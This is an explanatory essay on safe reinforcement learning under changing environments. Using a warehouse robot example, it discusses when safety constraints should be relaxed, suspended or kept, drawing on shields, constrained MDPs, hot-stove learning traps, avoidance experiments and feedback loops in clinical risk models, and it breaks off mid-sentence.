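# When agents should drop or revise old safety constraints as environments change

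## What safety constraints assume and how they go out of date

A safety constraint is a rule that restricts what an agent may do in order to prevent harm. The agent may be a robot, the control software of a car, or a program that uses a language model to operate other software. Engineers write some constraints in advance, such as a cap on a vehicle's speed. Agents learn others from experience, especially in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring higher rewards. Both kinds of constraint fit the environment as it was when they were written or learned. When the environment changes, someone (or the agent itself) has to decide whether to keep the old constraint. A relaxation is any change that permits actions the constraint used to forbid, including dropping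 the constraint altogether. A tightening forbids actions that used to be allowed.

Researchers call an environment nonstationary when the rules by which it behaves change over time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, gives the example of an autonomous car that engineers limit to 40 miles per hour because that speed suited the test environment. The limit can be dangerously low on a highway with faster traffic, and it is far too high off-road. Rain or snow can make it wrong even on a familiar street. Tomashevskiy adds that designers can usually set constraints only for the conditions an agent meets first, and that nothing guarantees those constraints will hold later.

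Suppose a warehouse robot carries goods down an aisle that crosses a forklift route. High shelving hides each forklift until it is almost at the crossing, so the robot stops there on every trip and waits before going on. Lately no forklift has come by. The managers may have moved the route, in which case the stop wastes time on every delivery. Or this may be a quiet spell, and another forklift will come.

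### Goal, hazard model, constraint, assumptions

When people talk about "the safety rule" at the crossing, they ordinarily combine four different things. The safety goal is the lasting aim of avoiding collisions with forklifts. The hazard model is what the robot or its designer believes about where forklifts cross, how often, and why. The constraint, "stop at this crossing", follows from the goal and the hazard model together. These three rest on environmental assumptions that perhaps nobody ever wrote down: drivers keep to the marked route, the shelves are where the map shows them, and the robot's brakes work as well as they did when new.

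If the forklift route moves, the goal stays the same, but the hazard model is now false and the constraint based on it no longer serves a purpose at the old crossing. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) bases a method called LILAC+ on this division. Goals such as avoiding collisions may stay stable while the concrete constraints that serve them change with the conditions.

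Software engineers had made much the same distinction by the 1990s. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) used the example of a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments. The controlling computer cannot enforce this directly, because it has no sensor for entries and no way to make visitors pay. It can detect a coin or a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the mechanism. Two facts about the turnstile connect these abilities to the requirement: a visitor cannot enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. Jackson and Zave keep statements of fact strictly separate from statements of what the customer wants, and they point out that observation could prove the statements of fact false.

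If the turnstile's lock wears out, visitors can push through the locked barrier and enter without paying, even though the software still meets its specification. An engineer who inspected only the code would find no fault, so someone has to inspect the turnstile itself. A robot that always stops correctly at the old crossing has the same problem if forklifts now run across the next aisle.

Safety engineers record why each constraint exists, which helps when someone proposes relaxing it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) has analysts begin with the losses that the people concerned cannot accept, such as injury or a wrecked vehicle. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to each loss and restate each hazard as a constraint that prevents it. For example, the hazard that aircraft violate minimum separation becomes the constraint that they must maintain it. Analysts link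 every constraint to its hazards and every hazard to its losses. A single constraint may prevent several hazards. The stop at the crossing, for instance, may also protect warehouse workers who step out from behind the shelving. A manager who knows only about the forklifts will drop the stop once they are gone, unaware that the workers still need it.

Leveson and Thomas use the word "hazard" more strictly than most people do, to mean a state of the system itself, such as a vehicle being too close to an obstacle, that leads to a loss when the surroundings are at their worst. They define it this way because designers can control the system but not conditions such as the wind. But whether a constraint has gone out of date depends on the surroundings, so the everyday sense is more useful for that question. In that sense, the hazard is the feature of the environment that can cause the harm, here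 the forklift traffic.

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, separates safety assumptions that were wrong from the start from those that became wrong. Boeing was wrong from the start about the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner. It assumed one battery incident in ten million flight hours, and two occurred in the first 52,000. The assumptions behind an air traffic system can be sound at first and gradually become wrong as the airspace grows more crowded than its designers expected. Assumptions also become wrong as equipment wears, people take shortcuts, and new hazards appear that the original analysis never considered.

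Sometimes people discover that an assumption has failed, but those who rely on it never find out. The safety of the space shuttle's booster rockets depended on pairs of rubber seals, called O-rings, failing independently of each other. Leveson recounts that tests had disproved this many years before the fatal Challenger flight, but nobody recorded the change in the database behind the launch decision. Leveson recommends that designers name in advance the foreseeable changes that call for a review, such as new construction, and plan a response to each. Operators should also keep checking whether the remaining assumptions still hold, since some changes will come unannounced. In the warehouse, a new floor plan should trigger a review of every stop on the map, but a forklift driver's private shortcut will go unnoticed unless someone is checking.

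### The constrained Markov decision process

Research on safe reinforcement learning usually expresses all this in a standard mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, and the agent picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent collects a reward $r$ and incurs a safety cost $c$, which is zero when nothing dangerous happens. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's way of choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward while its total safety cost stays, on average, within a budget $B$. Written out term by term, the version in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is:

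$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2} r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c_0+c_1+\dots+c_{T-1}\big]\le B$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the safety cost at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in a run, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over many runs under the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight, but safety costs are not discounted. For the robot, the state includes its position and sensor readings, and the actions are going, slowing and stopping. Each delivery earns reward, and each dangerous encounter with a forklift adds cost.

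A policy that causes one collision in a long series of otherwise spotless shifts may still keep its average cost within budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control* makes this point and adds a second, local limit on the cost of each action, recalculated as the agent uses up the budget.

The designers put the safety goal into the formula when they decide what counts as a cost, and the facts about forklifts enter through the probabilities of moving from state to state. The formula contains no explicit instruction to stop at the crossing. A robot trained in this way stops because stopping keeps its costs down, and this behavior is encoded across the many numerical settings of its policy. Further training can weaken such a learned precaution without anyone deciding to relax it, whereas relaxing a written rule requires someone to edit it, which leaves a record.

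The formula also treats the probabilities, the costs and the budget as fixed. Tomashevskiy's survey defines nonstationarity as a change in at least one of these elements, or in the states, actions or rewards, and classifies such changes by whether outside events, the agent's behaviour or both cause them. A constraint is harder to review when the agent may have caused the change. For example, forklift drivers who have learned that the robot always stops may no longer slow down for it. The crossing is then more dangerous than it was before the constraint existed, and relaxing the constraint would expose the robot to a danger that its own caution helped create.

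A safe set is the collection of states (or decisions) currently judged safe enough to use. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines it as every state from which some policy can still keep the total future cost within the budget. A shield is a component that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would break a specification.

Shields come with mathematical guarantees, but those guarantees depend on assumptions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery drone flying over a grid of cells, some containing buildings, in a southwest wind that may push it off course to the northeast. The computation works backwards from the crash cells. It marks as dangerous every cell from which the wind could force a crash whatever the drone did next, then every cell from which the wind could force the drone into one of those, and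 so on until no more cells qualify. The shield keeps the drone in the remaining cells, where it cannot crash as long as the model is right.

If the wind reverses, a shield computed for the old wind makes two kinds of error. It still bars the drone from cells on the near side of a building that are now harmless, and it lets the drone into cells on the far side from which the new wind can drive it into the wall. Könighofer and colleagues state that the guarantees are always relative to the model of the world. A shield cannot prevent a danger that its model omits. Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced shielding in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), had already named the need for such a model as the technique's main downside. They argued that the need is unavoidable wherever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, because those actions cannot be identified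 without some model.

Könighofer and colleagues note that learning algorithms that reliably settle on a good policy without a shield will also do so with one, as long as the shield's corrections stay fixed. Revising the shield during learning therefore removes the assurance that the agent will settle on a good policy.

### Four changes at the crossing

In the warehouse example, the hazard may disappear. If the company replaces its forklifts with conveyor belts, every stop from then on is wasted. People tend to mean this kind of case when they call a constraint outdated, and it is the only kind in which dropping the constraint is enough.

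The hazard may instead move. If the managers reroute the forklifts through the next aisle, the robot will keep stopping at the old crossing and drive through the new one without stopping. Removing the old stop would save time but would not make the robot safer. The goal now calls for relaxing the constraint at the old crossing and tightening it at the new one, and the tightening is more urgent. In the LILAC+ paper, Tomashevskiy distinguishes a constraint that has become obsolete from a correct new constraint that takes effect too late because the environment changed faster than the agent could adapt. A robot that needs several near misses to learn about the new crossing has the second problem, even if it ends up with the right rule.

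A hazard can also weaken. For example, forklifts may still use the route but only rarely, or they may drive more slowly under a lower speed limit. Slowing down might then serve the goal as well as a full stop, so a rule that can only be on or off suits this case poorly.

Finally, a new hazard may join or replace the old one. For example, forklifts may become rare while small automatic carts begin to use the same crossing. The stop wasn't introduced with carts in mind, but it now protects the robot from them. It is needed as much as ever, even though the recorded reason for it has weakened. Someone who checks only whether the original hazard has gone would wrongly remove the stop.

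All this is hard because the robot, standing at an empty crossing, receives nearly the same evidence in every case. The absence of forklifts could mean that the route has closed, that it has moved, that fewer forklifts use it, or that the drivers are on a lunch break.

### Two errors

A learner in changing conditions has to balance plasticity, the ability to take in new knowledge, against stability, the ability to keep what it already has. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes this tension in both brains and artificial neural networks. A learner with too much plasticity keeps losing what it knew, while one with too much stability cannot absorb anything new. Grossberg, who named the dilemma, describes the aim in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020) as learning quickly without catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt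 loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new.

The dilemma is sharper for safety constraints because the old knowledge may be false. Whether an agent should keep it depends on whether the hazard still exists.

| What is true | The robot keeps stopping | The robot no longer stops |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard has gone for good | Needless caution: each trip loses time | Sound relaxation |
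| The hazard is present or will return | Sound precaution | Mistaken relaxation: a collision becomes possible |

A hazard that has moved belongs in both rows, the upper row for the old crossing and the lower row for the new one.

Needless caution is easier to notice than mistaken relaxation. It makes every trip slightly less efficient, which anyone who measures deliveries can see. Mistaken relaxation usually does no harm for many trips before it does serious harm. An organisation under pressure to save money therefore sees a steady stream of reasons to relax its constraints and very few reasons to keep them.

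Leveson's account of the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a toxic gas escaped, follows this pattern. The operating manual called for a refrigeration unit to keep the stored chemical at a safe temperature. The plant was losing money, and someone turned the unit off, most likely to cut costs. The staff raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match. This changed the constraint but not the goal or the hazard, and it removed the chance of an early warning. A similar accident at the plant the year before had killed one person, but nobody fixed the hazardous operation.

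Caution can create danger as well as delay. Tomashevskiy's car, held to 40 miles per hour among much faster traffic, is in danger because it obeys its constraint. Similarly, a robot that stops in an aisle to avoid a collision may cause one if other vehicles now follow close behind it.

The errors also don't correspond exactly to stability and plasticity. An agent can mistakenly relax a constraint by forgetting it, which it doesn't choose to do. Even an agent with a perfect memory can deliberately relax a constraint based on poor evidence.

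### Suspending a constraint and deleting it

The lower row of the table includes hazards that will return. Forklift routes move back when building work ends, and winter follows summer. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) gives a definition that accounts for such returns. Its motivating example is a Mars rover that must adapt to new terrain and to its own wear, must not have to relearn terrain it has already crossed, and must never tip over while it learns.

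They divide the agent's life into tasks, each of which is a stretch of stable conditions. Every task $\kappa$ has its own transition probabilities, rewards, safety costs and budgets. Let $\tau$ be the current task and $\mathcal{T}_{\prec}$ the set of tasks on which the agent has already trained. Write $V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under the conditions of task $\kappa$ when it starts from state $s$, and $V^{\mathcal{C}_j,(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s)$ for the expected total of the $j$-th safety cost under those same conditions. The agent should then solve:

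$$\max_{\pi} V^{(\tau)}_{\pi}(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s)\;\ge\; V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^{*}_{\kappa}}(s)-\epsilon & \text{for every past task } \kappa\in\mathcal{T}_{\prec}\\[4pt] V^{\mathcal{C}_j,(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s)\;\le\; d^{(\kappa)}_{j} & \text{for every } \kappa\in\mathcal{T}_{\prec}\cup\{\tau\} \text{ and every cost } j \end{cases}$$

The top line maximizes performance on the current task. The first condition limits forgetting by requiring that, on each past task, the policy do no more than a small tolerance $\epsilon$ worse than $\pi^*_\kappa$, the best policy found at that time. The second condition is the safety requirement that, for the current task and every past one, each safety cost stay within that task's budget $d^{(\kappa)}_j$.

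Because of the small $(\kappa)$, the definition requires the present policy to keep within last year's limits only if last year's conditions return. A robot can therefore drive straight over the old crossing in this year's warehouse and still satisfy the definition, as long as it would stop there again if the forklifts returned.

This definition makes precise the difference between suspending a constraint and deleting it. Under the new layout, a robot that has suspended the stop behaves identically to one that has deleted it, so watching them at the empty crossing can't tell them apart. If the old layout returns, only the robot that suspended the stop will make it. Deleting the constraint violates the definition's condition for the old task even while the hazard is absent, whereas suspending it keeps that condition satisfied. The violation doesn't show in the robot's behavior until the old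 conditions recur, when the hazard is back.

Suspension is possible only if the robot can tell the two situations apart. Coursey and colleagues write the policy as a function of the state alone. If the robot's sensors report exactly the same state at the old crossing before and after the move, a single policy has to satisfy both tasks there, so it must keep stopping often enough to meet the old budget, even when stopping is no longer necessary. If the new conditions made stopping dangerous, there might be no policy that satisfied both sets of limits. The policy therefore needs some information about the context, meaning the conditions that determine which hazards are present. The LILAC+ formulation lets the policy depend on an estimate of the context as well as on the state. That estimate can be wrong, and a robot that mistakes the old layout for the new one will drive across without stopping,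 even though it still remembers how to stop there.

The definition is also narrow. Coursey and colleagues assume that conditions change abruptly and that the agent knows when a new task has begun. They treat safety as a limit on average cost, so a single violation need not exceed the limit. They note that if an agent must never violate a constraint, it becomes essential that it never forget safety-critical behaviour. The list of past tasks includes only conditions under which the agent has trained, so it omits any hazard the agent has not yet met. Even for familiar hazards, checking the old limits requires a simulator or stored data, because the old conditions are no longer present. In tests on simulated robots, Coursey and colleagues found that existing methods generally failed to preserve safety and old knowledge at the same time.

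Tomashevskiy's survey leaves catastrophic forgetting to separate research. Its formulation ties constraints to the present context and limits how long an agent may take to adjust, but it has no term that tests the policy against earlier conditions. That omission is reasonable if the environment never returns to an earlier state. In a warehouse whose routes change with the season, however, an agent may forget a required stop and cause harm when an old route returns, and the formulation doesn't cover that case.

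Coursey and colleagues' definition has the opposite gap, since it offers no way to retire a constraint. Once a task is on the list, its limits apply permanently, even if the company has scrapped all its forklifts. If the robot recognises its context reliably, the old limits don't slow it at the crossing, but they do make learning harder. Elastic weight consolidation protects old abilities by penalising changes to the network settings they depend on. In its standard form, the penalty grows with every task added, and Coursey and colleagues report that balancing reward, memory and safety becomes harder as it grows.

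## Why an unnecessary precaution persists

Coursey and colleagues' definition keeps old limits in force by design, but ordinary learning often keeps them without anyone having decided that it should. A learner that avoids a danger also stops collecting information about it, so if the danger goes away, the learner's own experience stays the same.

Suppose the warehouse robot can choose between two routes. The direct route crosses the forklifts' path and earns a reward of 10 if there is no collision and −100 if there is one. A detour avoids the crossing but takes longer, and earns 6. While forklifts use the crossing, 5% of direct trips end in a collision, so the direct route earns 4.5 on average and the detour is the better choice.

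The robot doesn't know these averages. It keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of what each route $a$ is worth, and after every trip it revises the estimate for the route it took:

$$Q(a)\;\leftarrow\;Q(a)+\alpha\,\big[r-Q(a)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the robot has just received and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far a single trip moves the estimate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the robot starts with estimates of 10 for the direct route and 6 for the detour. The first collision lowers the direct route's estimate to $10+0.1\,(-100-10)=-1$. The detour now looks better, so the robot takes it on every later trip. Since the formula revises only the estimate for the route taken, the robot's estimate for the direct route stays at −1, even if the company scraps its forklifts a week later and the direct route becomes worth 10 on every trip.

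Before the collision, the robot overestimated the direct route, valuing it at 10 when it was worth 4.5. That error led it to keep using the crossing until a collision exposed the mistake. When its estimate is too low, the robot avoids the only place where it could discover the error. Denrell argues in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2020) that learners that pursue options they rate well and avoid those they rate badly will correct overestimates but not underestimates. Denrell also finds a bias in learners that merely choose a disliked option less often. Excessive fear therefore tends to last longer than excessive confidence, although it may take an accident to correct the confidence.

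### The hot stove effect

Researchers call this bias the hot stove effect. Fujikawa explains in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* that the name comes from a cat that has jumped on a hot stove and will never jump on one again, even a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) used the effect to question the common view that people and organizations avoid risk and resist change because of their character or culture. They argued that learning could produce this behavior by itself, because a learner that repeats what has worked and drops what has failed ends up biased against risky options.

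A short calculation shows how strong the bias can be. Suppose a safe option always pays 0, while a risky one pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, so both average 0. Each learner chooses the risky option until its running total from that option falls below zero, then switches to the safe one for good. Half the learners switch after the first try, 69% have switched by the fifth, and all of them eventually do. If the risky option instead pays +1 on 60% of tries, it is better on average than the safe one, but two thirds of the learners still eventually switch, even though their rule contains no dislike of risk.

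An agent that learns faster is more likely to adopt an unnecessary precaution, because a single bad outcome lowers its estimate of an option further. With a learning rate of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the robot's first collision would have lowered its estimate for the direct route only to 7.8, still above the detour, and the robot would have kept using the crossing. *Predator or provider?*, which models how wild animals respond to a mix of dangerous and harmless humans, reports the same effect. Giving more weight to recent encounters made the simulated animals more likely to avoid humans whenever any of the humans were dangerous, and animals that had come to avoid humans completely could not learn to stay. The paper adds that such avoidance can be worthwhile if even a few humans are hunters. A robot with the lower learning rate, however, would need more collisions to learn about a real hazard.

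### A hazard that ends unannounced

So far the robot's error has come from learning too little about a crossing, but the error also gets worse with time. Suppose that each week there is a 2% chance that the managers close the forklift route for good, and that nobody tells the robot. The chance that the route is still open after $t$ weeks is $0.98^t$. After 52 weeks this is about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that the hazard is gone. A robot that learns only from its own trips, and has made none through the crossing, still has its first estimate.

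A robot that includes the 2% in its hazard model can lower its estimate without going near the crossing. It multiplies the original 5% risk of a collision by the chance that the forklifts are still there:

| Weeks since the robot last used the crossing | Chance that forklifts still cross | Estimated risk per crossing, learning from own trips only | Estimated risk per crossing, allowing for the hazard to end |
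|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 26 | 59% | 5% | 3.0% |
| 52 | 35% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 104 | 12% | 5% | 0.6% |

The robot's observations are the same in the last two columns. The results differ only because of an assumption about how long hazards last, and they depend heavily on it. If routes close at a rate of 0.5% a week, the chance that the hazard has ended within a year is 23%, but at 5% a week it is 93%. The robot cannot learn the closure rate at a crossing it avoids, so the rate has to come from elsewhere, such as records of how long other forklift routes have lasted.

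Hazards may also return. If a closed route has a 1% chance of reopening each week, the chance that forklifts are crossing after a year is 47% instead of 35%, and that chance never falls below one third, however long the robot waits. Almost any precaution will eventually look pointless under a model in which hazards can end but not return.

With the rewards given above, the direct route has the higher expected reward from week 16 onward. A robot that simply maximized expected reward would start driving through the crossing then, even though forklifts would still be more likely than not to be using it. Modeling the end of hazards keeps the precaution from lasting forever, but the robot may drop it too soon unless someone sets a stricter threshold for acting on its estimate of the hazard.

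### Precautions that are too broad

A learner can also acquire a precaution that is too broad from the start. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that survives extensive experience. In their experiments, people had to decide which bees to approach, and only a combination of two features distinguished the dangerous bees from the harmless ones. When participants saw the outcome only for bees they approached, fewer than a quarter learned the two-feature rule. Many instead avoided every bee with one particular feature. This kept them away from all the dangerous bees but also from some rewarding ones, and because they were never hurt, they were typically convinced that they had mastered the task. Most participants who saw the outcome for every bee, whether or not they approached it, learned the correct rule.

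So the participants could learn the rule, but most of them lacked the evidence. Rich and Gureckis also attribute the trap to selective attention, in which people who have found one feature that seems to predict danger stop looking at the others. After a collision at a poorly lit crossing on a forklift route, a robot could likewise learn to avoid every poorly lit crossing. According to Liu et al. (2025), this kind of trap persists even when learners have many chances to test the options that would prove them wrong, and people caught in it often fail to notice when the rewards change. An agent with an overly broad precaution may therefore be slower than others to notice that the environment has changed.

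An unnecessary precaution is more likely to persist when conditions are comfortable. *The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people repeatedly chose between two identical options after early trials had misled them into thinking one was better. When both options gave a reward only a quarter of the time, people kept trying each of them and lost the false impression. When both gave a reward three quarters of the time, people stuck with their favorite and the impression lasted for the whole task. Similarly, a robot whose detour works well enough has little reason to check the crossing again.

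### Avoidance in animals and people

In the best-known experiment on persistent avoidance, by Solomon, Kamin and Wynne (1953), dogs learned to jump a barrier when they heard a buzzer that had been paired with electric shock. The experimenters then turned the shock device off for good but kept sounding the buzzer. The review *Avoidance learning* recounts that the dogs were still jumping long afterward. A dog that jumps in time feels no shock whether the device is on or off.

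Very little experience can establish a lasting precaution. Church (1963), in a review of research on punishment, describes ten dogs that received a shock to the foreleg when they began to eat from a dish of pellets. They stopped eating after an average of 1.7 shocks, and none ate there again over the next three days, with 20 trials a day. In a similar experiment with cats, most refused food in the apparatus for months, although they were severely hungry and were not punished again.

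Other animals do recover. Solomon (1964) describes hungry rats that learned to run down an alley to food and then received shocks near the goal. They hung back at the start and made abortive approaches, but once the shocks stopped they eventually ran to the food again. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* gives an example of slower recovery in rodents. At first, the animals received shocks about ten seconds after a light came on and could not escape. The experimenters then opened an escape route and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the rodents fled faster and faster, even though the shocks had stopped. They kept fleeing for many more trials, but by trial 270 they were staying past the moment when the shock used to arrive, and so began to get evidence that it no longer came.

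*Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) tested the mechanism directly in people. Participants learned that certain signals led to a shock and that pressing a button would prevent it. The researchers then presented one of the signals repeatedly without any shock. One group could press the button during these presentations, and a control group could not. Afterwards both groups faced the signal without the button. The control group had largely stopped expecting a shock, and their skin conductance, which rises with fear, had fallen. The group that had been able to press the button still expected the shock and still reacted strongly. They had been through the same harmless presentations, but they could attribute the absence of a shock to the button.

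Evidence on the size of this effect in people is mixed, as *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* acknowledges. Its two experiments suggest that this is partly because precautions differ in how completely they remove the threat. Precautions that made the shock impossible prevented participants from learning that it had gone. *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* let people choose how much to avoid, not just whether to. Those who avoided more at the end of the harmless stage had a larger rise in their expectation of shock at the next test, although their skin conductance showed no such pattern. Offering a competing reward made people avoid less, and they then began to learn that the signal was harmless. If this carries over to machines, a robot that slows down at the crossing would learn more than one that never goes there.

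The burden a precaution imposes matters for the same reason. Participants in Lovibond and colleagues' procedure lost nothing by pressing the button, and *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* argues that such low-burden precautions may be especially persistent. If so, the precautions that waste the least are the most likely to remain after their hazards are gone, which is tolerable until many of them accumulate.

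Two studies of rats help separate missing evidence from other causes of persistent avoidance. In three experiments, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* compared rats that had learned to avoid a shock with a matched group. After the shocks stopped, both groups heard the warning sound repeatedly and their fear faded similarly, so past avoidance had not damaged the animals' ability to learn. Some strains of rat, however, resist even good evidence. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes a nervous strain that avoided less by the end of each shock-free session but began the next session by avoiding again. The missing observations are necessary for dropping a false fear, but they may not always be enough.

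### Shields and blocked actions

Like the button, a shield can hide the fact that a hazard has ended. The delivery drone's shield is out of date because the wind has reversed. When the drone proposes a move that is now harmless, the shield substitutes another, and the drone arrives safely. The log records the proposed move, the substitute and its safe result, but not what the proposed move would have done, because the drone never made it. After a thousand interventions, the log looks the same whether all of them prevented crashes or none did, and an engineer could easily mistake the large number for proof that the shield is needed.

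If the designers also penalize the drone for every blocked proposal, it learns to stop proposing such moves, and then there are not even interventions to record. The engineer may conclude that the shield doesn't hurt the drone's performance. A learned fear is an estimate that new data could in principle revise, but a fixed shield doesn't change with the drone's experience.

Some precautions still let the agent observe the hazard. A robot that stops at the crossing and looks can count the forklifts that pass, and a drone with a wind sensor can detect that the wind has changed direction without flying near a wall. This helps only if the agent or its operators use the observation. The update formula above would not use the forklift count, because it revises the value of "go" only after the robot has gone.

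### The cost of random exploration

The usual reply is that agents should explore. Many reinforcement learning algorithms choose a random action a small fraction of the time so that they never permanently stop updating an estimate. Suppose the robot makes 100 trips a week and takes the direct route on one of them regardless of its estimates. If the forklifts have gone, it will gain one uneventful crossing a week as evidence.

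But the forklifts may still be there. With a 5% risk per crossing and a 2% chance each week that the hazard ends, the probability that the robot has a collision before the route closes is

$$\frac{0.05}{1-0.95\times 0.98}\approx 0.72$$

The robot is more than twice as likely to crash before the hazard ends as to reach that point unharmed. Exploring a tenth as often lowers the chance of a crash before then to about 20%, but leaves only about five crossings a year. Even with the forklifts still running, a robot would get through five crossings unharmed 77% of the time, so it would learn little from a year of such exploration.

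Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a collision would do. If it dents a cart, the robot can repair the damage and use what it learned on many later trips. If it kills someone, no later benefit makes up for it, and if it destroys the robot, the robot can't use what it learned. Random exploration is also badly timed, because it sends the robot through the crossing as often in the first week, when the forklifts are certainly there, as in the hundredth. Exploration has drawbacks even in harmless laboratory tasks. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* found that young children explored more than adults in a task containing a learning trap and understood the task's true structure better, but notes that such exploration can lead to greater losses than sticking with what already seems to work.

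Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, accepts permanent avoidance instead. Ameloot considers an option whose reward alternates indefinitely between +5 and −10, switching every 800 uses. When a standard learning algorithm repeatedly sampled this option, its estimate rose and fell with the reward. An agent that acted on those estimates and kept exploring would return each time the option improved and be harmed each time it turned bad. Ameloot's own algorithm, A-learning, permanently rules out an action the first time it leads to harm, with "no second chance". This policy is sensible if the hazard keeps coming back and a safe alternative exists, but if the hazard has ended, the agent stays needlessly cautious forever. The agent has no way to find out which kind of hazard it has met.

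Another source of information may reveal whether the precaution is still needed. In Rich and Gureckis's experiments, most people escaped the trap once they could see the outcomes of choices they had not made, without having to approach more bees. A camera above the crossing could similarly show the robot whether forklifts still pass while it keeps to its detour.

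## How uneventful experience erases a needed precaution

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and drop a precaution that still protects it. Suppose forklifts still use the crossing and the robot stops there on every trip. The stops prevent collisions. After a year the managers see an empty accident log and decide that the crossing is safe, when it is safe only because the robot stops.

The managers drew a wrong conclusion from uneventful data. A learned precaution can also fade through further training, without anyone drawing a conclusion. These failures look the same from the outside, since a robot that used to stop no longer does. Better reasoning about risk can correct the wrong inference, but it does not help an agent whose knowledge of the danger has been overwritten.

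### Mistaking the effect of a precaution for the absence of danger

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the wrong inference with influenza. When no one is vaccinated, the measured risk is high, so health authorities vaccinate widely. The next assessment finds a much lower risk, and anyone who didn't realize that vaccination had lowered it would stop vaccinating.

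The same thing happens when engineers retrain a model that predicts risk. Let $X$ stand for what a doctor knows about a patient, and let $Y$ be 1 if the patient later needs emergency care and 0 if not. The first model, $\rho_0$, learns from a period when nobody had a prediction to act on, so it estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$, the ordinary risk for such a patient. Doctors then see its scores and treat the patients at high risk. A second model that learns from the newer records estimates

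$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid X,\ \mathrm{do}[\rho_0(X)]\big]$$

where $\mathrm{do}[\rho_0(X)]$ means that someone computed the old score and gave it to people who could act on it. If a drug raises the risk of emergency admission and doctors respond to the scores by taking patients off it, the second model will underestimate the danger of the drug. Its low predictions hold only while doctors keep receiving the old warnings, and those warnings end when the new model replaces the old one.

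Repeated retraining can make a precaution come and go. Suppose 5% of trips through the crossing would end in a collision if the robot never stopped. Every quarter the managers fit a new risk model to the last quarter's trips and order the robot to stop whenever the predicted risk is above 1%. The first model predicts 5%, so the robot stops and has no collisions. The next model predicts zero, the managers cancel the stops, and the collisions return. Liley and colleagues write the process as $\rho_{e+1}=h(\rho_e)$, where $h(\rho_e)$ is the risk observed after people act on the prediction $\rho_e$. A higher prediction leads to more precautions and so to a lower observed risk. They prove that if $h$ has a slope of −1 or steeper at the point where prediction and observation agree, the predictions eventually alternate between two values.

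When the response is weaker, the predictions converge. If each percentage point of predicted risk leads to precautions that remove half a point of actual risk, successive models predict 5%, 2.5%, 3.75% and 3.1%, approaching 3.3%. The model then looks accurate because its predictions match the observed risk. But 3.3% is the risk with the precautions in place, and a manager who removed them because of that figure would face a risk of 5%.

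Scotland's health service faces this problem nationally. Since about 2012, family doctors there have been able to see a monthly score for nearly every resident that predicts the chance of an emergency admission in the next year. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the score's successor, which was trained on the records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when doctors were already using the older score. When a doctor acted on that score and prevented an admission, the records make the patient look healthier than they would have been without the doctor's action.

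The error can also discredit a working warning system. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A hospital that judged the model by such results might switch it off.

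One remedy Liley and colleagues discuss is a hold-out set, a group of cases for which nobody uses the score, so the data still show the risk without it. In a hospital, this means leaving some patients without a warning. In the warehouse, it means sending the robot through a live crossing without stopping, which is as dangerous as random exploration. A robot that stops and looks can instead log near misses, when a forklift passes and would have found the robot in its way had it not stopped.

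### Too short a memory for a rare hazard

Even a robot that logs every near miss can go wrong if the hazard is rare. Suppose a forklift comes through at the wrong moment once in 10,000 crossings on average, and that each crossing is independent of the others. The robot estimates the risk from its last 5,000 crossings, or about a year's work at 100 trips a week. The probability that this window contains no dangerous forklift is

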